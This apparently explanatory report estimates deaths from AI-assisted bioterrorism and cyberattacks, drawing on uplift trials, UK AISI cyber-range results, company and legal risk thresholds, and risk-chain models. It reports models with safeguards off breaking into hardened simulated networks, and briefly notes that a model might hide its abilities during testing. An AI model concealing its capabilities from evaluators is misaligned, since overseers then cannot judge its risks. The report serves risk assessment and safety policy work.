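Anthropic had decided beforehand that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that five times or more would add significant risk. The measured uplift was just under 2.8 times. But with only eight to ten people in each group, the true uplift could easily have been higher, and Anthropic released the model under stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out the danger. Graders judged only the participants' written plans, and nobody tried to carry one out.

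*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found a larger effect on work that people can do entirely at a computer. Novices attempted eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets that experts had also attempted, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so the novices could have got more out of them.

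### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran the largest trial of hands-on work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 could use the internet, but with AI tools blocked. Everyone worked alone on tasks that together resemble how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know who had used AI.

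Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). Subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without.

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In growing cells, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, the share of people who reached the step was higher in the AI group. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an analysis they devised afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

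So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial like this would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the difference. The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, because Active Site provided an equipped laboratory and all the materials.

| Trial | People | Task | Result with AI, compared with the internet alone |
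|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 45 | Written attack plans | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 100 | Information for an attack | No significant difference |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 to 10 per group | Written acquisition plans | 2.5 times the score |
| Zhang, 2026 | Novices | Biology tasks on a computer | 4.2 times the accuracy |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 | Laboratory work | 5.2% finished, compared with 6.6%; about 1.4 times the success on a typical task |

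### How high scores and small gains fit together

The confidence interval for the computer tasks starts at 2.63, just above the top of the range for the laboratory tasks, 2.62. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, which more plausibly reflects differences in what people were doing.

The measured uplift depends partly on how much time people have. Participants in the laboratory had about 150 hours, so people without AI could eventually find much of what a chatbot would have told them on the first day. Suppose that, in a single afternoon, 20% of people find the right instructions with a search engine and 80% find them with AI. The uplift is fourfold. If the figures after eight weeks are 80% and 95%, the uplift from the same AI is less than 1.2-fold. The eight-week case is closer to the situation of an attacker with months to spare, though an impatient attacker might give up within an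 afternoon.

Novices also can't easily tell a good answer from a bad one. In the DNA assembly task, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. People with AI placed their first orders sooner than those without it, but they were no more likely to order the right things. Experts, including those who write exam questions for AI, might have caught such errors.

Some skills are hard to put into words. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video shows how to hold the equipment and what healthy cells look like. The models could have examined photographs of the participants' work, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded one.

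The data don't really support the explanation that people simply used AI too little, because heavier users did no better than light ones in the cell-growing task. How quickly newer models close the gap between exam and laboratory results depends on its cause. It should close quickly if novices mainly struggle to get good answers out of AI, as models make fewer mistakes and their questions to users improve, but more slowly if novices mainly lack hands-on practice, at least until robots do more of the work.

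### The critique two years on

The claim that chatbots offer little more than a search engine is out of date. In July 2025 Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, said this "may have been true in 2024 but is definitely not true today" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Barak works for a company that sells AI, but both Anthropic's trial and the computer tasks support his statement.

The claim that physical work remains a barrier has held up better. The Active Site trial is the best evidence for it, but only for novices and the models of mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that the newest systems could do. The trial also weakened one version of the argument, because more than half the novices managed to grow cells with only the internet, and this was supposed to be the sort of skill that people learn from a mentor.

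Specialised biological tools may also be less of an obstacle than in 2024, when it was reasonable to say that few people could operate them. A general model that can rebuild such a tool from a scientific paper could presumably help a less skilled person run one, although rebuilding a tool is still a long way from making anything with it.

Nobody has run the whole-chain study that Peppin and colleagues asked for. It would have to cover obtaining materials, finding somewhere to work and avoiding the police, and no ethical experiment could include a real attack. Researchers therefore have to estimate the risk for the whole chain from separate pieces of evidence and a good deal of judgement.

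### A network that nobody defended

Cyberattacks are easier to test, because an attack on a simulated network uses much the same software as an attack on a real one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds such networks, which it calls cyber ranges. Breaking into one of them completely, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps. AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts in the spring of 2026, and that it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model averaged 16.

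On 1 December 2026 the institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both OpenAI models had fully compromised a hardened company network in every run they completed, without human help. The institute hadn't planted a way in, so the models had to do original security research. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

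The conditions favoured the attacker. The models' safeguards were off, a setup error gave the models more starting access than the institute intended, and nobody was defending the network. AISI said in an earlier report that its ranges, unlike well-defended networks, lacked active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alerts. A real security team might notice an intruder partway through an attack and shut it out.

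Other tests used real software. OpenAI's staff had GPT-6 Astra look for flaws in a widely used browser, and after 29 hours it had found previously unknown ones and combined them into a working attack. The attack worked on a build of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and the model took another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release. The security company Irregular gave the same model 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. It solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

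No one could estimate a number of deaths from these results, even with a perfect score. AISI's result covers only breaking in, which is the first step towards a deadly blackout. The same break-in could kill nobody or thousands of people, depending on what the computers control. The $168 cost does suggest that money would stop very few people from trying if they had a model without safeguards.

### Death counts in company policy and law

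OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for handling dangerous capabilities, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause harm on that scale, which OpenAI associates with making a known pathogen. OpenAI associates the next level, "Critical", with an expert who wants to make a novel pathogen.

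OpenAI, though, decides whether a model has reached a level by testing its capabilities, not by estimating how many people it might kill. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sets of tests for High and Critical. In cybersecurity, the definition of Critical doesn't mention deaths. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said that a model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

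Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, similarly has a threshold for AI that significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons. Another threshold covers help with new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. The comparison with COVID-19 is the closest either company comes to the scale Gates described, but it doesn't include a number.

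State laws use much lower thresholds. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

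| Policy or law | Harm that defines the danger | How the rule applies |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | The company tests each model's capabilities |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3 | No count; the higher biological threshold refers to damage far beyond COVID-19 | The company assesses each model's capabilities |
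| California's SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Computing power used in training decides which models count; large developers then set and test their own capability thresholds |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | At least 100 killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | The computing power and cost of training decide which models count |

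California's figure of 50 deaths is one twenty-millionth of Gates's billion. The 2003 blackout in New York City, with about 90 deaths, would have exceeded it. Lawmakers have good reason to choose a low number, because they want companies to take precautions long before millions of lives are at stake. But a company can therefore correctly report a "catastrophic risk" under the law without believing that anything like a billion deaths is possible.

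The gap between definition and test also leaves companies a lot of discretion, because no exam score corresponds to 50 deaths or to several thousand. A company has to decide whether a model's results mean it could help a novice kill that many people, and two companies with identical results could decide differently. A company can also apply a risk level as a precaution, as OpenAI did when it first applied the High level in biology, to ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice in this way, but chose to act as if it could.

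### Did AI cross the biological threshold in 2026?

Gates told Ezra Klein that AI had crossed the cyber and biological thresholds early in 2026. The date is about right for cyber. Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step network test that spring, and in September OpenAI declared GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level.

Whether AI has crossed the threshold in biology depends on which threshold Gates meant. In August he had described it as AI that makes it easier to build a bioweapon. Anthropic and OpenAI began treating that threshold as crossed in 2025, when they tightened safeguards for Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent, respectively, because they couldn't rule the danger out. The laboratory trial that summer then found that AI had helped novices only modestly, if at all.

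Gates went further with Klein, saying that small groups can now do the kind of pathogen design that once took a nation state. That is closer to OpenAI's Critical level, but in November 2026 the company still rated GPT-6.2 Astra only High in biology. Mowshowitz, often a harsh critic of OpenAI's safety work, doubted that the model deserved a Critical rating but wasn't sure. The two pandemic experts found the model weak at inventing threats, and SecureBio saw no jump in its biological abilities.

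This evidence counts against Gates's stronger claim, though not decisively. Tests of whether AI can help design something new are the least developed, and a model that cannot come up with an idea by itself could still be very useful to an expert who already has one. AI may have passed the threshold Gates describes without any published test detecting it, but no published result singles out early 2026 as the time it did.

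Someone designing a new pathogen wouldn't be limited to what nature has already produced, as a novice copying a known one would be. Gates's figure of a billion deaths therefore depends heavily on AI reaching the more demanding threshold, design, and the evidence that it has done so is weaker than for the lower one.

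## From capability to expected deaths

Even if everyone agreed that AI had crossed a threshold in biology, that alone would not be enough to estimate a number of deaths. Somebody also has to want to carry out an attack, try it and succeed, and the attack then has to kill people. Analysts connect these steps in an event chain, from someone's intention to a number of deaths, and give each step its own probability.

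### The chain and what AI adds to it

The shortest useful version has three quantities:

expected deaths per year = A × p × D

Here *A* is the number of attempts per year, *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *D* is the average number of deaths when one does. To find AI's share, an analyst works out the product for a world with AI (subscript 1) and for a world without it (subscript 0), and subtracts:

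deaths that AI adds per year = A₁p₁D₁ − A₀p₀D₀

AI could increase all three quantities. More people may try if the work looks easier, a larger share of them may succeed, and the attacks may be deadlier. If AI doubled each quantity, expected deaths would rise eightfold, although each change alone would only double them. Uplift trials, such as the one in which novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory, measure only part of *p*.

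### A worked example

Every number in this example is invented. Someone attempts an attack once every two years on average, so *A* is 0.5. Without AI 0.1% of attempts succeed, and with AI 0.5% do. Of the successful attacks, 99% kill 100,000 people and 1% kill a billion. The average toll of a successful attack is then:

D = (0.99 × 100,000) + (0.01 × 1,000,000,000) = 10,099,000

The rare billion-death attack accounts for 99% of that average. Expected deaths are about 5,000 a year without AI (0.5 × 0.001 × 10,099,000) and about 25,200 with it, so AI adds about 20,200 a year.

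The chance of a billion deaths sounds much less alarming. With AI, it is 0.5 × 0.005 × 0.01, or 1 in 40,000 a year, up from 1 in 200,000. The higher figure is about a fifth of the lowest estimate for natural epidemics, which was one billion-death epidemic every 8,500 years. Most people in this invented world would never see a successful attack of any size, because one happens on average only every 400 years.

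The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Expected deaths AI adds per year | Yearly chance of a billion deaths, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,200 | 1 in 40,000 |
| AI also doubles the attempts, to one a year | 45,400 | 1 in 20,000 |
| AI raises the success rate only to 0.2% | 5,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Ordinary successful attacks kill 1 million | 22,000 | 1 in 40,000 |
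| 1 in 1,000 successful attacks kills a billion, instead of 1 in 100 | 2,200 | 1 in 400,000 |

The expected death toll depends mostly on the assumed frequency of the billion-death attack, for which no data exist. Making that attack ten times rarer lowers the toll by almost 90%, while making ordinary attacks ten times as deadly raises it by only 9%.

The chain can also be used to check larger claims. For attacks to be 50 times as likely as nature to kill a billion people, the yearly chance of such an attack would have to be at least 0.6%. In this example, it would be only 0.5% even if every attempt succeeded. Anyone who claims that attacks are 50 times as likely must therefore assume more attempts or much deadlier ones, not only more capable attackers.

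### Righetti's estimate for lone attackers

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses real evidence to fill in a chain of this kind. Righetti, who works at the AI policy non-profit GovAI, asked how much the risk would rise if AI passed tests that companies could run in practice.

He considered only attacks by one to five people with no organisation or government directing them. The attack had to use a contagious disease, and it counted as an epidemic if it killed more than 10,000 people within three years. He chose these attackers partly because they are among the people least able to succeed today, so AI could make the most difference to their abilities.

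In his main scenario, AI passes two tests. In a randomised trial, AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who can complete the laboratory work on a known virus within three months. A panel of judges then rates the attack plans that graduates write with AI at 7 out of 9, or "satisfactory". Teams with only the internet had scored 3.5 in an earlier RAND study.

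Righetti divided potential attackers into three groups. Arrows in the table show the changes he assumed if AI passed both tests.

| Input | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who could afford an attempt | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could do the laboratory work | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
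| Share of those who could manage the rest of an attack | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| People per million who would try in a given year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

The best-supported estimates are the numbers of people, which Righetti scaled up to the world from American records of degrees and household wealth. He knew of no published trial of novices doing the laboratory work, so for that he relied on a survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, an earlier assessment by 12 specialists, and error rates in other skilled work such as surgery.

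He also estimated that about half of attackers give up each time the required effort doubles. As a rough check, he looked at how long people keep up diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. According to the survey, most of the graduates who would succeed without AI would need to work for at least a year, and few would persist that long. AI would therefore add most to the risk by making the work quick enough for people who would otherwise give up.

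To estimate the chance of completing the rest of an attack, including avoiding detection by the police, Righetti looked at comparable crimes. Only 2 of 32 plots to assassinate an American president since the Second World War injured the target, while 18 of 23 sophisticated heists succeeded. Those cases give a success rate of anywhere from 6 to 78%.

The number of people who would try is the weakest input. Righetti counted about two people with science degrees in 30 years who might have chosen such an attack if they could have carried it out. But public records leave out plots that police quietly stopped or attackers abandoned. For one toxin, the records show about one American incident every three years, while some specialists told him that more than ten people a year actually intended to use it.

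He then assumed a 20% chance that a released virus would cause an epidemic, based largely on private conversations with experts. He assumed that an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people on average, based on studies of natural pandemics. To allow for uncertainty, he ran the calculation 100,000 times on a computer, drawing each input at random from its plausible range.

| Scenario | Yearly chance of an epidemic (90% range) | Expected deaths per year (90% range) |
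|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.15% (0.02 to 1.4%) | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) |
| AI passes both tests | 1.05% (0.15 to 12.75%) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| AI also helps to find a more dangerous virus | 1.3% (0.17 to 14.6%) | 52,000 (4,000 to 985,000) |

In the main scenario, AI adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. Righetti valued each life at about $8.75 million, following a US government agency, so the added harm comes to roughly $100 billion a year in this scenario and about $440 billion in the last one. None of these figures accounts for safeguards, because he wanted to help companies and governments judge what safeguards would be worth.

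### How much of the increase comes from the test

Righetti's main scenario starts from a laboratory trial, but most of the increase in risk comes from assumptions that the trial wouldn't test. Multiplying his central figures gives a yearly chance of an epidemic of about 0.16% at the start and 1.13% with AI, close to his simulated results. If only the graduates' success rate changes, which is what the trial measures, and it goes from 1% to 11%, the chance rises from 0.16% to 0.47%, which is about a third of the full increase. The rest comes from his assumptions that AI would also help PhDs and people without degrees, and that twice as many people outside the PhD group would try.

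Those assumptions are reasonable, because more people will presumably consider a crime if AI makes it easier. But a company could run the trial perfectly and still know little about two thirds of the effect. Righetti's own checks support this. Raising graduates' laboratory success alone to 10% left expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising their willingness alone to 1 in a million left them below 33,000. Raising both pushed expected deaths above 100,000.

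AI hadn't passed his laboratory test by the middle of 2025. An eight-week trial that summer found no gain from AI in completing the core tasks, though it was too small to rule out a modest one. Righetti's proposed trial would have the same problem. With 100 people split into two equal groups, success rates of 1% and 11% would produce an average of 0.5 successes in one group and 5.5 in the other.

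In the eight-week trial, 6.6% of the novices without AI finished, well above Righetti's 1% baseline for graduates. The trial was easier than a real project, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests the baseline may be too low. A higher baseline would mean that the risk today is greater and that AI would add less to it.

### What the estimate implies about a billion deaths

The figures that Righetti calls expected deaths seem to be medians, the middle results of his simulations, rather than averages. His central inputs imply this, because 0.15% of 2.5 million is 3,750, but he reports 2,000. The difference matters because a few very high death tolls can pull the average far above the median. If his results follow a log-normal curve, their average is about four times their median, so the average number of deaths that AI adds would be closer to 50,000 a year than 12,000.

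A toll of a billion is very unlikely in his main scenario. He estimated with 90% confidence that an epidemic would kill between 100,000 and 10 million people. If possible tolls follow a log-normal distribution with that range, about 1 epidemic in 2.5 million would kill more than a billion people, and the yearly chance of such an epidemic with AI would be around 1 in 240 million. In the scenario with a more dangerous virus, he raised the top of the range to 100 million, which brings the yearly chance to about 1 in 25,000 by the same calculation.

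That extrapolation goes far beyond the range he meant to describe, so neither number deserves much trust, but the contrast between them is more informative. Between the two scenarios, his estimate of expected deaths rises less than fourfold, while the implied chance of a billion deaths rises almost 10,000-fold. The invented example and Righetti's main scenario have similar totals, at 20,200 and 12,000 added deaths a year, but their chances of a billion deaths differ by a factor of about 6,000. A reader therefore can't infer the chance of a billion deaths from the expected deaths alone.

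The cut-off has a large effect on the average too. In the studies of natural epidemics that Righetti used, the average toll was mostly between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths. When he left out events that killed more than 100 million people, it fell to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

### The reviewers and the stated limits

Righetti asked six subject experts and five superforecasters to redo his estimates, paying the experts $1,000 each and the superforecasters $400. The median answers across both groups were a yearly chance of 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it, and 2,000 expected deaths without AI and 8,000 with it. These answers were close to his, probably partly because everyone had read a draft with his reasoning and numbers.

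Reviewers disagreed widely, and for some inputs the plausible ranges of two reviewers did not overlap. Uncertainty also grew along the chain of estimates. The reviewers' typical range spanned a factor of about 10 for the number of capable people, 100 for the chance of an epidemic and 1,000 for deaths.

Righetti's estimate excludes states, larger groups and agents that don't spread from person to person, and he suggests treating it as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI. He also thinks that better evidence won't remove all the uncertainty, particularly about how many people want to carry out a biological attack. He concludes that if AI passed the tests, the risk would justify targeted safeguards but not an overreaction, since tens of thousands of expected deaths a year must be weighed against other public health priorities.

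Righetti gives the share of graduates who could manage the rest of an attack as 26%, 33% and 50% in different places. With 50% for everyone outside the PhD group, the yearly chance of an epidemic with AI would be about 2% instead of 1%. That is well inside his stated range, but the difference is a reason to treat his results as rough magnitudes.

### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

SaferAI, a French non-profit, has built similar chains for cyberattacks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) set out the general method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They multiply the number of attackers by the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm per success. They use incident records to estimate each quantity without AI, and then ask experts how it would change if AI could solve a particular test task. Like Righetti, they run simulations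 to combine the answers.

They also tested one of their reviewers, a cybersecurity expert, by replacing three of the 12 probabilities they sent for checking with false values and reasons. The expert objected to all three. This is mildly encouraging, although the test involved only one person and deliberate errors.

An earlier pilot shows how hard it is to turn a test score into a probability. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, studied a single step, in which criminals who have already tricked their way into a large company try to create and install malicious software. Forecasters had put the criminals' chance of success without AI at 25%. Experts looked at five puzzles from a hacking benchmark, ordered by how long the fastest human team had taken, and estimated the criminals' chance of success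 if each puzzle were the hardest that AI could solve.

The answers implied a chance of 30 to 35% with 2024 models, and 40 to 65% with AI that could solve the whole benchmark. AI models have since broken into a hardened simulated network without human help, so the higher range probably applies now. But only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers dropped two of them for misunderstanding what was asked.

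The experts worked in two groups with the same material. For the second-hardest puzzle, one group's final answers were 55 to 60%, and the other's were 33%. The first group thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so AI that solved such puzzles would help them greatly. The second thought that real attacks are messier than puzzles and that few criminals know how to use AI well. Because the experts disagreed about what a puzzle score means, Murray and colleagues concluded that building more puzzles wouldn't settle the question. They recommended uplift trials, which are closer to the real task.

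In December 2025 SaferAI published full chains for nine kinds of cyberattack. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) found that the AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine. The increase came from more attackers in some cases, and from more attempts, a higher chance of success or more damage in others. The experts disagreed much more about the numbers of attackers and attempts and the amount of damage than about the chances of success, partly because a probability can't go above 100%.

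Murray and colleagues measured harm in dollars, so their results can't be compared with Gates's figure of a billion deaths or Righetti's estimates of deaths. They advised against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. They published the numbers so that other experts could see where they disagreed.

SaferAI bases its estimates on benchmarks, which anyone can run on a new model within days. It can therefore update the estimates with little effort, but experts have to guess what a score means for real attacks. Righetti based his estimate on a laboratory trial that resembles the real work, but such a trial takes months, and the models it tests are out of date by the time it ends.

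### An earlier dispute about dangerous virus research

Scientists argued over a chain like this before today's language models existed. Some laboratories alter viruses to learn what might let the viruses cause a pandemic. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security estimated how many people such work might kill if a worker was accidentally infected.

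They started from American records of four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years of work at the relevant safety level, or 0.2% per laboratory per year. They put the chance that an infected worker would start a pandemic at 5 to 60%. Multiplying the two gave each laboratory a roughly 0.01 to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic each year. They thought such a pandemic could kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people, and estimated 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths for each year that one laboratory did this work. Both totals correspond to the 0.1% end of the probability range.

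The Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier, whose own experiments had helped start the controversy, responded in 2015. He calculated that an accident in his laboratory would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby's range was equivalent to once in 1,000 to 10,000 years, so the two estimates differed by a factor of between 3 million and 33 million.

Most of that gap came from two inputs, the rate of laboratory infections and the chance that an infection would spread. Lipsitch and Inglesby used the infection rate for high-security laboratories in general. Fouchier used a far lower rate, arguing that the four recorded infections involved bacteria or fungi, not viruses, and that his laboratory had extra protections. He also thought that vaccination, drugs and quarantine would nearly always stop an infected worker from passing the virus on, whereas Lipsitch and Inglesby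 put the chance of wider spread at 5% or more.

Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that the accident record was a better guide than assumed reductions for each safeguard. Fouchier was right that laboratories differ and that an average may be unfair to a careful one, but Lipsitch and Inglesby's objection is more persuasive because small assumed reductions multiply into an enormous one. If five safeguards each let through 1 accident in 10, together they let through 1 in 100,000, provided that they fail independently. They don't always do so, since a worker who doesn't notice or report an exposure defeats both the quarantine and the drugs.

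An estimate of once in 33 billion years also requires near-perfect confidence in the calculation. If Fouchier had allowed a one in a million chance that his reasoning was wrong and the true yearly risk was 0.01%, his estimate of the risk would have more than quadrupled.

Righetti cites a related exchange between Fouchier and the biosecurity analyst Lynn Klotz as an example of experts reaching "vastly different conclusions" from similar models. Two people estimating deaths from AI can likewise agree on every step that leads to those deaths and still produce estimates that differ by a factor of a million.

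### Where chains break

An analyst treated the safeguards in Fouchier's laboratory as independent when they were dependent, which made an accident look too unlikely. The same mistake can make an attack look too unlikely. Suppose an attack has three stages, and a tenth of would-be attackers are skilled. Skilled people pass each stage 90% of the time, and everyone else passes 1% of the time. On average, 9.9% of attackers would pass any one stage, and cubing that figure gives a success rate of about 0.1%. The true rate is 7.3%, or 75 times as high, because the people who pass the first stage are nearly all skilled.

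Righetti warned his reviewers about this, calling it the "multiple-stage fallacy". Avoiding it means estimating the chance of success at each stage only for people who got through the previous ones. This is difficult, and one reviewer told him that the laboratory and practical stages were too intertwined to separate.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that more people would probably attempt an attack if success became more likely, and that their method doesn't yet capture this. Righetti accounted for this by doubling the number of people willing to attack in two of his groups, but he had to choose the factor of two himself.

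Omitting routes makes a total too low, since each added route can only raise it. Murray and colleagues counted 560 combinations of attacker, target and method in cybersecurity, and modelled only some of the most plausible. Within each chain, they also set the chance of success by an unlisted path to zero, for simplicity. Their choice favours attacks that have happened before, which they thought acceptable for one-year forecasts. The same choice would be harder to defend for an unprecedented event such as a billion deaths.

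Attackers also adapt, and a person who finds one way blocked may try another. If attackers can get around a safeguard, an analyst who assumes that it stops 90% of attempts at one step will overstate its benefit. Adaptation can also lower the risk. Most people who want to kill have simpler weapons available, and many would presumably turn to them if a biological attack proved slow.

Defenders will have AI too, and it could help laboratories develop vaccines, health agencies spot outbreaks and companies fix software flaws. In the invented example, AI makes success five times as likely, so if better vaccines and faster detection cut the average toll to a fifth, AI would add no expected deaths. If they cut it further, AI would reduce expected deaths. Righetti's main scenario changes what attackers can do but keeps the severity of an epidemic the same, which is sensible for measuring the value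 of safeguards but doesn't forecast AI's overall effect.

Estimates that start from test results will all be too low if testers fail to draw out everything a model can do, or if the model hides its abilities. Murray and colleagues expect this uncertainty to outweigh any other input once analysts include it. They also say that their method probably underestimates harm with a heavy tail, because they ask experts about the average and not the full spread of outcomes. Pandemic deaths have a heavy tail, so the method would probably underestimate them. Murray and colleagues recommend a separate model for extreme events.

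Finally, multiplying guesses can produce a figure that looks like a measurement, such as "1.05% a year". A headline is likely to leave out the range, which here runs from 0.15% to nearly 13%.

### The case for calculating anyway

Governments and companies have to decide how much to spend on safeguards whether or not anyone estimates the risk. A company that releases a model without an estimate has still treated the risk as small enough, and outsiders can't check its reasoning. Because Lipsitch, Inglesby and Fouchier published the inputs to their estimates, other scientists could see that the argument was about infection rates and quarantine, and could look for evidence on both.

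Other industries already have numerical limits on risk. American aviation rules require that failures which would prevent a safe landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying. Murray and colleagues want regulators to set comparable limits for AI. These would be much harder to enforce, because engineers can test aircraft parts thousands of times, and the parts don't change their behaviour to defeat the rules.

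A numerical prediction is also easier to prove wrong than a vague one such as "a significant increase". If a chain of estimates predicts ten times as much damage from cybercrime and losses stay flat, analysts have to revise it. An estimated probability of a billion deaths is much harder to test, because even at 1 in 1,000 a year, a century would probably pass without such an event. Analysts can only check the earlier steps, such as how many novices complete the laboratory work or how many plots the police discover.

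Some decisions don't need a precise estimate. Suppose a safeguard would prevent half of the deaths that AI adds in Righetti's main scenario. At his value for a life, it would be worth about $50 billion a year, or about $5 billion if his estimate is ten times too high. A company that could install the safeguard for $100 million would do so in either case. If the estimate were a million times too high, which is less than the gap between Fouchier's estimate and those of his critics, the benefit would be only about $50,000 a year, and the safeguard would be a waste of money.

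## What forecasters and experts say when asked about deaths

Righetti used a survey of experts and superforecasters for the parts of his chain where he had no laboratory data. Other researchers skip most of the chain and ask people directly how likely a given number of deaths is. This is called expert elicitation, a structured way to get probabilities from people who know a subject. The results usually include a probability and a date, both of which Gates left out.

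### How an elicitation works

The organisers choose participants, fix a question, and collect probabilities with reasons. They then show people each other's answers, let them revise, and combine the results. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a version called the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously. The researchers recruited 272 people who had worked on AI or its risks for at least two years, or had made at least three substantive research contributions. In September 2025, for every AI risk they knew about, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The researchers circulated the spread of answers and the reasons, and invited revisions in October and November.

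Anonymity makes people less likely to defer to a famous colleague. Sharing reasons can help people notice when they seem to disagree only because they read the question differently.

The wording of the question matters most. On average, participants gave a 21% chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if nobody took extra precautions, and 12% if governments and companies made cost-effective efforts. But harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something intangible such as democracy. A very expensive computer worm that killed nobody would qualify, so 21% isn't the chance of a million deaths. To get a forecast of deaths, the question has to specify a number of deaths and leave out other kinds of harm.

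The estimate also depends on how the answers are combined. Suppose five people put the chance of some disaster at 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The median is 0.1% and the average is 2.2%. Organisers often report the median because one extreme answer can't move it much. But expected deaths depend on the average, which here is 22 times as high.

### More than 100,000 deaths

Righetti's survey came from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments and studies how to improve them. In the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%.

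The Institute then asked for conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely an event is if something else happens first. The median expert's estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Superforecasters gave similar answers.

Experts estimated the effect of safeguards for a different scenario, in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make a particular virus in the laboratory. The median expert put the yearly risk in that scenario at 1.25%. The estimate fell to 0.4% if companies also kept their models proprietary and protected them against prompts designed to bypass their safety rules, and governments made DNA suppliers screen customers and orders. These answers imply that the safeguards would remove about nine tenths of the added risk.

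Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030. The Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had matched them by April 2025, within months of the survey.

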